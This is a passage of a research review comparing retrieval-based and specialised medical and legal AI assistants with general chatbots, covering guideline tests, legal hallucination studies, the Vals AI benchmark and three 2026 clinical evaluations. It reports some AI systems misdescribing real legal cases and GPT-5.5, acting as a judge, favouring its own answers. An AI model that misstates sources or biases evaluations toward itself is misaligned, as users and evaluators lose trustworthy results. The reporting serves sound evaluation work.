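The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on how the graders work. In an earlier round, three oral surgery specialists found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, while Claude flagged 36%. In a later round, the specialists' overall rate was close to Claude's (16.5% and 18.2%). By then, Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the specialists still guessed which ones did correctly 98.5% of the time, so their grading was not effectively blind.

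The reference answers come from the guideline the system searches, so retrieval in effect gives the model the answers. That suits a hospital that wants its staff to follow the guideline, but the test can't show how retrieval would affect cases the guideline doesn't cover.

Finding the right passage is also easier in one relevant document than in the whole medical literature. The top five passages retrieved from the single document included 92% of the reference passages, whereas the wider search that Kim, Sohn and colleagues examined covered only 40.7% of the required facts. When Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations.

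A repeat of the comparison used 25 new questions on the same guideline. Retrieval raised the average accuracy score by 1.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.30), and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 32% to 1%.

### Web search or the right document

Vollmer's base models could not search the web, but ordinary chatbots can, and many guidelines are online. A hospital might therefore get the same benefit without building anything. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested general models alone, with web search, and with the guideline itself.

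Researchers wrote 30 short cases in which a US guideline and a guideline from another country or from Europe recommend different brain or spine imaging. In acute stroke, for example, US protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French practice favours early MRI. When the prompt didn't mention a guideline, all three models, including the French Mistral Large and the Chinese DeepSeek R1, followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases.

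The team then wrote two versions of each question, one naming the American guideline as the one to follow and one naming the other, which made 60 questions. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the score on the 30 non-US questions in brackets.

| Model | Alone | With web search | With the guideline as a PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 56.7% (36.7%) | 85.0% (80.0%) | 95.0% (90.0%) |
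| Mistral Large | 55.0% (30.0%) | 73.3% (63.3%) | 86.7% (80.0%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.3% (30.0%) | 65.0% (50.0%) | 90.0% (86.7%) |

o3 got 23 more questions right with the PDF than it did alone, and 17 more with web search. Mistral Large gained 19 with the PDF and 11 with search, while DeepSeek R1 gained 19 and only 4. On the American guidelines, DeepSeek got 24 right with search, down from 26 without it. How well web search can replace a document therefore depends on the product doing the searching. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better.

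The comparison has two weaknesses. Bazerbachi and colleagues used APIs to test the models on their own but the companies' public websites for the other two conditions, so the harness changed along with the information. A person also chose the right PDF and the model read all of it, so a retrieval system that had to find the right guideline among hundreds would probably do worse.

Medical training did not make up for lacking the document. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, got 15 of the 30 American questions right in English, but only 1 of the other 30. Its small size (4 billion parameters) may be part of the reason.

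### Patients' records and new diseases

A patient's record is a clear example of information a model can't know. Without the notes it can only guess, so the useful measurement is how well it reads them. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 8,036 five-option questions about patients' care, based on the discharge summaries of 967 patients at a Boston hospital. Twelve medical experts checked the questions. A follow-up to each question asks which sections of which notes support the answer.

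The 24 models in the test had all of the patient's summaries in the prompt, so they did not need to search for them. They still did worse at identifying the supporting sections than at answering. Doctors need to know where those sections are to check an answer. The questions about a patient build on one another, and an early mistake made later ones more likely. Models that did well on older tests with single questions did not reliably do well on this one.

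Advice after an operation is partly textbook knowledge and partly a hospital's own protocol. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compares four versions of a model on simulated patients' questions. Of the 120 questions scored for medical accuracy, the baseline model got 102 right, the version with retrieval 110, the fine-tuned version 109, and the version with both 116. Retrieval and fine-tuning helped about equally here, whereas in Buskila's test on exam questions only the medically trained model did clearly better. The experts who wrote the material may have favoured questions it could answer.

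Long COVID ought to suit retrieval well, since the research changes quickly and no treatment has been proven to change the course of the disease. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built on Claude Opus 4.8 that searches expert guidance, new papers, trial registrations and reviews. On 50 questions, GPT-4o scored the chatbot's answers an average of 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for OpenEvidence, a commercial medical assistant. The test didn't include Claude Opus 4.8 alone, so it can't show whether the four sources improved the answers.

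### Custom GPTs with uploaded files

Vollmer and colleagues also tested a custom GPT. They uploaded the guideline to it, switched off web browsing and the code interpreter, and told it to search the file before answering. In the first round, the specialists rated its accuracy 3.80 out of 5. They rated four open-weight (freely downloadable) models without the guideline between 2.54 and 2.86. But only the custom GPT ran on GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guideline.

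The later round added plain GPT-5, which scored about 0.4 points below the custom GPT's 4.58 on Claude's scale. GPT-5 with the team's own search system scored 4.48, and the gap between that and the custom GPT could easily be due to chance. The team could therefore use free software to reproduce most of what the custom GPT did. However, they collected the custom GPT's answers in late 2025 and the plain model's in July 2026, so only their own search system has an exact control.

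Four other studies show how much the choice of comparison matters:

- *Real Customization or Just Marketing* compares a course assistant, set up with instructions and course documents, with ordinary ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The assistant could answer questions such as a request for a problem like those in chapter 4, which ChatGPT could not. On general questions about the subject, the two did not differ significantly.
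- *Custom GPTs Enhancing Performance and Evidence Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o?* tests a custom GPT on an emergency medicine exam. The custom GPT ran on GPT-4, and it did worse than plain GPT-4o, the newer model.
- *The Potential Clinical Utility of the Customized Large Language Model in Gastroenterology* reports that a customised GPT and plain GPT-4o both did at least as well as a doctor in specialist training, and slightly worse than an expert.
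- *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* uses GPT-4o in three configurations to write practical exams for medical students. The personalised version wrote more clearly than the standard one but tended to leave information out. A version that simulated several agents did best on both accuracy and clarity.

Four of these five studies include a plain model with the same name as the custom GPT's base. In the gastroenterology study, the customised GPT may have run on a different base from the plain GPT-4o tested alongside it. The clearest result comes from the course assistant, where uploaded files helped with questions about the files but made no measurable difference on other questions.

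The emergency medicine result raises the possibility that a newer base model improves performance more than an overlay on an old one. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* provides weak support for this. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.39 for correct and safe instructions without retrieval and 6.24 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4 scored 6.82 without retrieval.

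### Real cases, wrongly described

Legal publishers own large libraries of cases and commentary, and in 2023 and 2024 they began selling assistants that search them. One Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim on more than 200 legal questions in spring 2024. They compared GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval to three legal assistants: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters.

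The team counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported a statement. Anything else, such as a refusal or an answer without citations, counted as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw answered about 41% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Practical Law's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and hallucinated on more than one in six.

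All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they answered fewer questions. Among direct answers, the hallucination rate was about one in five for Lexis+ AI and close to half for each of the other two, whose rates were not significantly better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer some questions it would otherwise have declined.

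Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The opinion describes the law, so a search for the right words would find it, but the model then has to distinguish the background of the case from its outcome. A program that only checked whether the cited case exists would miss this error.

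Westlaw's tool also wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Ordinary text search doesn't account for which court outranks another or which ruling came later, so a legal AI tool needs additional components to do this.

The study is good evidence against the publishers' claims, but it compared products, so it can't isolate the effect of retrieval. The GPT-4 model it tested is now old and had no web search.

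### ChatGPT with web search against legal tools

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published its first legal report in February 2025. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), that report tested tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Readers then asked Vals AI to include a general product, and in October its *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with the legal research tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

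In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers to 200 questions on US law that large law firms had helped to write. It later dropped one question because of an error. ChatGPT had its usual web search, so the baseline was the general product rather than the bare model. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

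Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal tools. The graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, so 80% is the share of available points earned, not the share of answers that were fully right. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average legal tool on five of the ten types of question and tied on one.

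The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher on sources. Sources count for 40% of the overall score, so this adds only 2.4 points, but the difference may matter more to a lawyer, since a brief needs authorities that a court will accept. One question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT found two of the three states but cited only an article, not the laws. None of the legal tools found all three.

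With web search, ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal tools on questions that needed the latest guidance, as those tools often search only their own databases. It also did as well on questions involving several states or jurisdictions as on the rest, while the other participants, including lawyers, did worse on them. There were only 14 multi-jurisdiction questions, so this result could easily change with a larger set.

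All four AI products beat the lawyers overall, scoring 74% to 78% against 69%. Part of the gap arose because the lawyers gave shorter answers, which sometimes left out points the graders were looking for. Lawyers did better where a question depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and got full marks, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, with some treating it as a real estate question.

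The choice of products limits what the Vals AI report can show about legal tools in general. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, which would make the published tools look better than the field as a whole. But the absent companies also own some of the largest libraries, so their tools might have cited better sources than the three tools Vals AI tested.

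Vals AI gave each product every question as a stand-alone prompt, with no follow-up, and named the jurisdiction to search. It left out workflows that only some legal tools offer, such as one for comparing the laws of all 50 states. These choices made the comparison fairer but excluded some of what customers pay for.

### Law students with a search tool or a reasoning model

A benchmark can't show whether a tool improves a lawyer's finished work. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their legal analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

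Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, retrieves legal sources and writes parts of the prompt for the user. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Both companies gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

As Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of the University of Michigan's law school, describes, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in a random arrangement. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results from the working paper:

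| Measure | Vincent AI (retrieval) | o1-preview (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work, on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% better | 10% to 28% better |
| Time taken, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

The reasoning model improved quality more, and on three tasks it also improved the depth of the legal analysis. According to the working paper's abstract, the retrieval tool led to fewer hallucinations, about as many as students produced without AI. Hallucinations were rare in both groups, with at most 254 pieces of work per tool. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

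Accuracy followed neither pattern. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped students analyse a single legal complaint. The complaint came with the task, so the model had to reason about the source rather than find it.

The trial compared whole tools, so it can't show how much of Vincent's effect came from retrieval. Vincent may have run on a weaker model than o1-preview, and its ready-made prompts may have helped too. Schwarcz and colleagues expected the combination of retrieval and reasoning to do better than either alone, and current products often have both.

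Newer general tools have continued to improve students' work. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% in a later trial of about 100 students, which Schwarcz co-authored.

### What licensed and private documents still add

By July 2025, ChatGPT with web search had caught up with three specialised legal tools on accuracy, so a lawyer who only needs a quick, correct answer may gain little from paying for one of them. The specialised tools were still better at finding and citing good authorities. Vals AI attributes this to the tools' own databases, even though these consist mainly of public material. It thinks this gap may close as more products adopt Deep Research, OpenAI's system for long, multi-step searches.

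Web search can't reach a patient's record or a hospital's internal protocol, so any model needs someone to supply the document. This doesn't always require a specialised assistant. Bazerbachi and colleagues got scores of 87% to 95% with the ordinary "attach document" button on general chatbots. A hospital with thousands of documents has the harder problem of finding the right one, which the studies with a single guideline don't test.

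A licensed library doesn't have to come with its own assistant. Users can already reach Midpage's legal research from inside ChatGPT, for example. With this arrangement, researchers could make a comparison that none of these legal studies made, by having the same base model answer the same questions once with the open web and once with the licensed library.

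## Specialised clinical assistants against frontier models

Three large studies from mid-2026 compared clinical assistants with frontier models, the strongest general models of the time. All three tested finished products, which leaves the same gap as in the evidence on legal assistants. Their findings also conflict. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that frontier models gave better answers than two clinical assistants. A group led from the University of California, San Francisco, found that physicians preferred one of those assistants, OpenEvidence, to frontier models. A Stanford and Harvard group found that four clinical assistants, including OpenEvidence, made fewer dangerous errors than leading general models.

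OpenEvidence is a free, advertising-funded search engine for doctors that draws its answers from peer-reviewed journals (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). US physicians send it more than a million questions a day.

### Frontier models ahead at NYU

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published the NYU study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes with a paid subscription to the clinical reference UpToDate. They compared the two clinical tools with the frontier models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with general search tools switched on.

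The frontier models beat both clinical tools on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. The team then took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT during routine care. They also tested Google's AI Overview, the free summary in ordinary search results, on these questions. Twelve physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

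The *Peer Review File* (2026) that the journal published with the paper gives the average scores. It also classifies the notes that graders left on answers they had scored 1 or 2:

| System | Average score | Notes on factual errors | Notes on missing safety information | Notes on disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
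| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All twelve physicians ranked the frontier models above the clinical tools, and every statistically significant difference was between the top three systems and the bottom three. The clinical tools did about as well as a free feature of Google Search.

OpenEvidence scored lowest of the six systems on clarity, averaging 2.84, although Vishwanath's team described its correctness as comparable. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, its other three ratings average about 3.37, which is still below the frontier models' overall scores but much closer to them. The team concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication, not knowledge. The graders' notes partly support this, since 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers were about OpenEvidence.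 But it also drew the most complaints about missing safety information, which is a more serious fault than poor layout. The notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide.

Graders flagged harmful content and hallucinations at rates that did not differ significantly between systems. A sample of 100 questions could easily miss a difference in rare errors, so this result doesn't show that the systems are equally safe.

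UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the frontier models refused 1% to 3%. These refusals could explain much of UpToDate's low average score. If graders had given every refusal the lowest possible score, UpToDate's other answers would average about 3.7, level with Gemini's. Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the question, and a hospital might prefer a tool that sometimes declines to answer.

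Graders often disagreed on the exact score. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but most scores were 3 or 4, so this was likely even by chance. The ranking is more reliable than any single rating because it averages 300 ratings per system on each of the four dimensions.

### The referees' objections

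The study was much narrower when it reached the journal. That version, described in a preprint by Vishwanath and Oermann (2025), compared the clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only the two public benchmarks.

One referee objected that the HealthBench result was circular because OpenAI had created the benchmark, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. The team replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But those were also the three frontier models in the test, and the referee replied that some circularity remained. The team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

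Another objection was contamination. Both benchmarks are public, so the frontier models may have seen the questions in training. The NYU clinicians' questions had never been public, and the team had physicians rate the answers to them partly to address this objection. The physicians again rated the frontier models higher, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The objection about access is harder to answer. The researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but used APIs for the frontier models, and a website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. They replied that the clinical tools had no public API. When the referee suggested matching the length or format of the answers, they declined because layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is reasonable for a product comparison, but it means that formatting affects the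 result, and a grader who already used OpenEvidence might have recognised its style.

The frontier models also had the advantage of being tested later on the public benchmarks. The team queried OpenEvidence in September 2025 and UpToDate in November, but the frontier models in February 2026. They queried every system in February for the clinicians' questions, which is another reason to give those more weight. The MedQA result is also out of date, since Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's newer Darwin model has a perfect score on that test.

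A second referee asked whether the frontier models might lead only because their makers were updating them so quickly. The authors agreed that this was possible, and that specialised tuning and retrieval could become more valuable if general models improve more slowly. They had already dropped a claim that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial.

### The companies' objections

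Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study and a public apology. The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to power an in-house medical assistant, that it had refused, and that the paper then appeared. It called this an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the university required. Even if the company's account is right, such a conflict would affect the study's design more than the scores, which came from blinded physicians.

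OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, also accused the team of ignoring contamination in MedQA and HealthBench. That criticism does not apply to the private questions.

UpToDate raised a stronger objection, that the sample was small, nobody could reproduce the study, and it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The team published its scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders cannot rerun the test or check the answers. The physicians also judged correctness from their own knowledge, without an agreed right answer for each question.

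Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that physicians' overall ratings would favour frontier models because they write more fluently. The clarity scores fit that explanation. She still found the clinicians' questions the most convincing part of the study, as did Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on the Stanford and Harvard study.

### 149 physicians prefer OpenEvidence

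Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence that month, lightly reworded to protect privacy. Many ask for a specific fact, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, or how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes. The team released the questions, answers and ratings as a public benchmark called Real-POCQi.

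The systems were OpenEvidence and three general models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four answered through APIs, and the general models again had web search. The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who each got questions in their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names, and chose the better one or called them equal.

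The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference is +100 points for a system that graders always prefer and 0 for one with as many wins as losses. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +24.7 points. Against GPT-5.5, for example, graders rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and equally accurate in the remaining 40% or so. The +24.7 points do not mean that 24.7% more of OpenEvidence's answers were correct, partly because graders can rate one correct answer as more accurate than another.

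The table gives the accuracy win differences in the main analysis and several checks, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for OpenEvidence.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, citations hidden | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 (27.8 to 43.5) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
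| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 (5.4 to 13.9) | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 (27.3 to 40.4) | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Graders without an account | +22.6 (15.4 to 29.7) | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| The system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 (9.3 to 25.0) | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| HealthBench questions instead | +14.1 (3.3 to 25.3) | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

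OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources, by 26 to 39 points in the main analysis. Longer answers tended to win, which probably hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was shorter, so length can't explain its lead.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the authors worked for the company. They specified the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may like its style of answer more than those who didn't respond.

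Graders without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, by 22.6 points for accuracy and by between 28.7 and 44.3 points on the other four measures. Familiarity may explain part of the difference between graders with and without an account, but it is unlikely to explain why those without one preferred OpenEvidence.

The ratings of sources are weaker evidence. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was for the quality of its sources, but graders could not see the citations and could judge only by the guidelines and studies mentioned in an answer's text. When graders could see the citations, the lead grew from 38.8 to 59.3 points, although the citations may also have revealed which system wrote the answer. Graders agreed with one another on ease of checking barely more than they would by chance.

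Accuracy here is a specialist's judgement of which answer was more accurate. Graders had no reference answer and took a median of 127 seconds to submit each comparison, which covered two answers and five ratings. That is long enough to notice a wrong dose in a familiar treatment, but not to look up an unfamiliar trial.

### AI judges against physicians

Feng and colleagues also had each of the three general models repeat the physicians' task, using the same questions and pairs of answers, with the systems' names hidden. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' in placing OpenEvidence first, but matched much less well for the other systems.

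The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Guessing would get about half of all pairs right.

| AI judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
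| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 47% |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy, where the physicians had ranked it last. Combining the three judges did not fix the problem. The differences between systems were also larger in the judges' assessments than in the physicians'.

This finding casts some doubt on the HealthBench result at NYU, where a panel of general models from the same three companies graded answers that included their own. HealthBench's rubrics list specific criteria, which leave graders less discretion than an open choice between two answers, so the bias may have been smaller. The finding doesn't affect the NYU physicians' ratings.

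### Weighing errors by harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm could follow if a doctor did exactly what an AI system recommended. The team released a fully revised version of its benchmark, NOHARM, in July 2026. The benchmark's 100 core cases come from written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Each case has ten variants that change details that should not affect the advice.

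In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no error in this advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the dose, using protective drugs and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker response.

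For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is also an error. The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the greater the possible harm from an error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

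The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines recall, the share of needed actions that the answer includes, and precision, the share of its recommendations that are appropriate. Both give an action a weight of 1 if its consequences are mild, 8 if they are moderate and 24 if they are severe.

Suppose a case calls for seven actions, of which two would risk severe harm if omitted, one moderate harm and four mild harm. Their weights add up to 2 × 24 + 8 + 4 = 60. An answer that leaves out one of the two critical actions covers six of the seven, but its recall is only 36/60, or 0.60. If it also recommends one mildly inappropriate action, its precision is 36/37, or 0.97. The F1 score is then

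2 × 0.97 × 0.60 / (0.97 + 0.60) = 0.74

Without the weights, the same answer would score 0.86.

A program built on two Gemini models matches each answer to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if an answer implies a follow-up visit without stating it, the program often counts an omission, even though a doctor might have understood. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the benchmark strongly favours systems that state everything explicitly.

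### Four clinical tools make fewer severe errors

The main analysis covered 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. The potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% of cases for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and as a group had higher F1 scores than the four best general models. Their scores also fell less when the team changed irrelevant details of a case.

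The methods section describes search as a feature of the clinical tools but does not mention turning on web search for the general models. The general models therefore probably ran without search, unlike in the other two studies. If so, some of the clinical tools' lead may come from having any search at all.

AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the tools as AMBOSS's own LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. It reports that LiSA had the highest F1 score, 86.15%, and the lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9%. Lazarus, writing in Fortune at about the same time, reported that Doximity Ask had performed best. This evidence is a poor basis for a hospital to choose between them, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four.

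The clinical tools' lead was smaller in the first version of the benchmark. LiSA scored 62.3% and the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. Glass Health scored 59.0% and GPT-5 58.3%. The benchmark was later revised, so it is unwise to compare these scores with the July ones.

#### Priming prompts

Wu and colleagues first gave every system the cases as written, then repeated the test with a priming prompt that asked for complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words. The prompt raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools already had instructions suited to medical advice and the extra ones interfered with them.

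Some of the clinical tools' advantage on an unprompted test therefore comes from instructions that anyone could type into a general chatbot. But the clinical tools stayed ahead under every prompt. They did better without the priming prompt than with it, so they would also beat the primed general models if each group used the prompt that suited it. The rest of their lead must come from something other than this instruction, such as retrieval, a better base model, extra training or more carefully written instructions.

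#### The contamination check

The team had released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they built two systems that had memorised the public cases. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and expert recommendations in its prompt. The other was MedGemma, a small medical model, fine-tuned on the public cases. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

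None of the real systems showed this pattern, which is good evidence that none had memorised the public cases. The check might miss a maker who had used the public cases to learn what style of answer scores well, such as a long list of explicit actions, because that would raise scores on the private cases too.

#### What the companies made of it

Nadler also objected to Doximity's result. He told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let systems with perfect memories ask for "re-tests", and that NOHARM had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues report one such request, in a side test that researchers ran by hand. An unnamed maker asked for a repeat, saying its system was being updated, and they show both results. For the main test, they asked the makers of the clinical tools for connections that would not store the questions. This addresses part of Nadler's concern, but they had to rely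 on the makers to comply.

In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) told readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" but promoted another result from the same study, which recorded what physicians used when they could choose any resource. They used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of the 202 responses (about 45) and all outside general chatbots combined for 19.8% (about 40). A difference of five responses is weak evidence of which tool physicians prefer, and it doesn't show which gives safer advice.

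### A trial with 101 physicians

Those choices come from a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. They wrote two plans with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same program scored their plans for harmful errors and omissions.

On average, physicians wrote better plans when they had access to GPT-5.4 or to any resource than when they had no AI. Some physicians with access didn't use AI, and the difference was larger when plans were compared by actual use instead of access. This comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

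Physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged only 1.8 messages with the assistant per case on average, and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. The team calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either achieved, so each caught things the other missed. However, physicians were never asked to accept every suggestion, and in practice they would have to reject the bad ones.

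The trial is good evidence that a general model can help generalist physicians with these cases. It can't show whether a clinical tool would help them more, because no group was assigned to one. Wu and colleagues compared the resources that physicians chose for themselves and found that only some were associated with better plans, but this comparison has the same self-selection problem.

### Where the designs differ

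| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Clinicians' queries to a hospital GPT, plus MedQA and HealthBench | Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, plus HealthBench | Requests for specialist advice |
| Clinical tools reached through | Websites | API | API |
| Web search for general models | On | On | Not mentioned |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with AI judges for HealthBench | 149 physicians matched by specialty | AI program using physicians' ratings of actions |
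| Measure | Score for each answer alone | Preference between two answers | Actions included or omitted, weighted by harm |

Each set of real queries came from users of one kind of product. Clinicians may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a medical search engine, and each product may do best on the questions its users have learned to ask it. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model. If others do the same, a sample from OpenEvidence will contain more quick lookups, and a sample from a hospital's GPT more of the open-ended questions that general models answer well.

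But the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench and got opposite results. At NYU, AI judges graded the answers with HealthBench's rubrics and scored the frontier models higher. Feng's physicians compared the answers directly and preferred OpenEvidence. The difference must therefore come mainly from the grading, the versions of the products or how the researchers accessed them.

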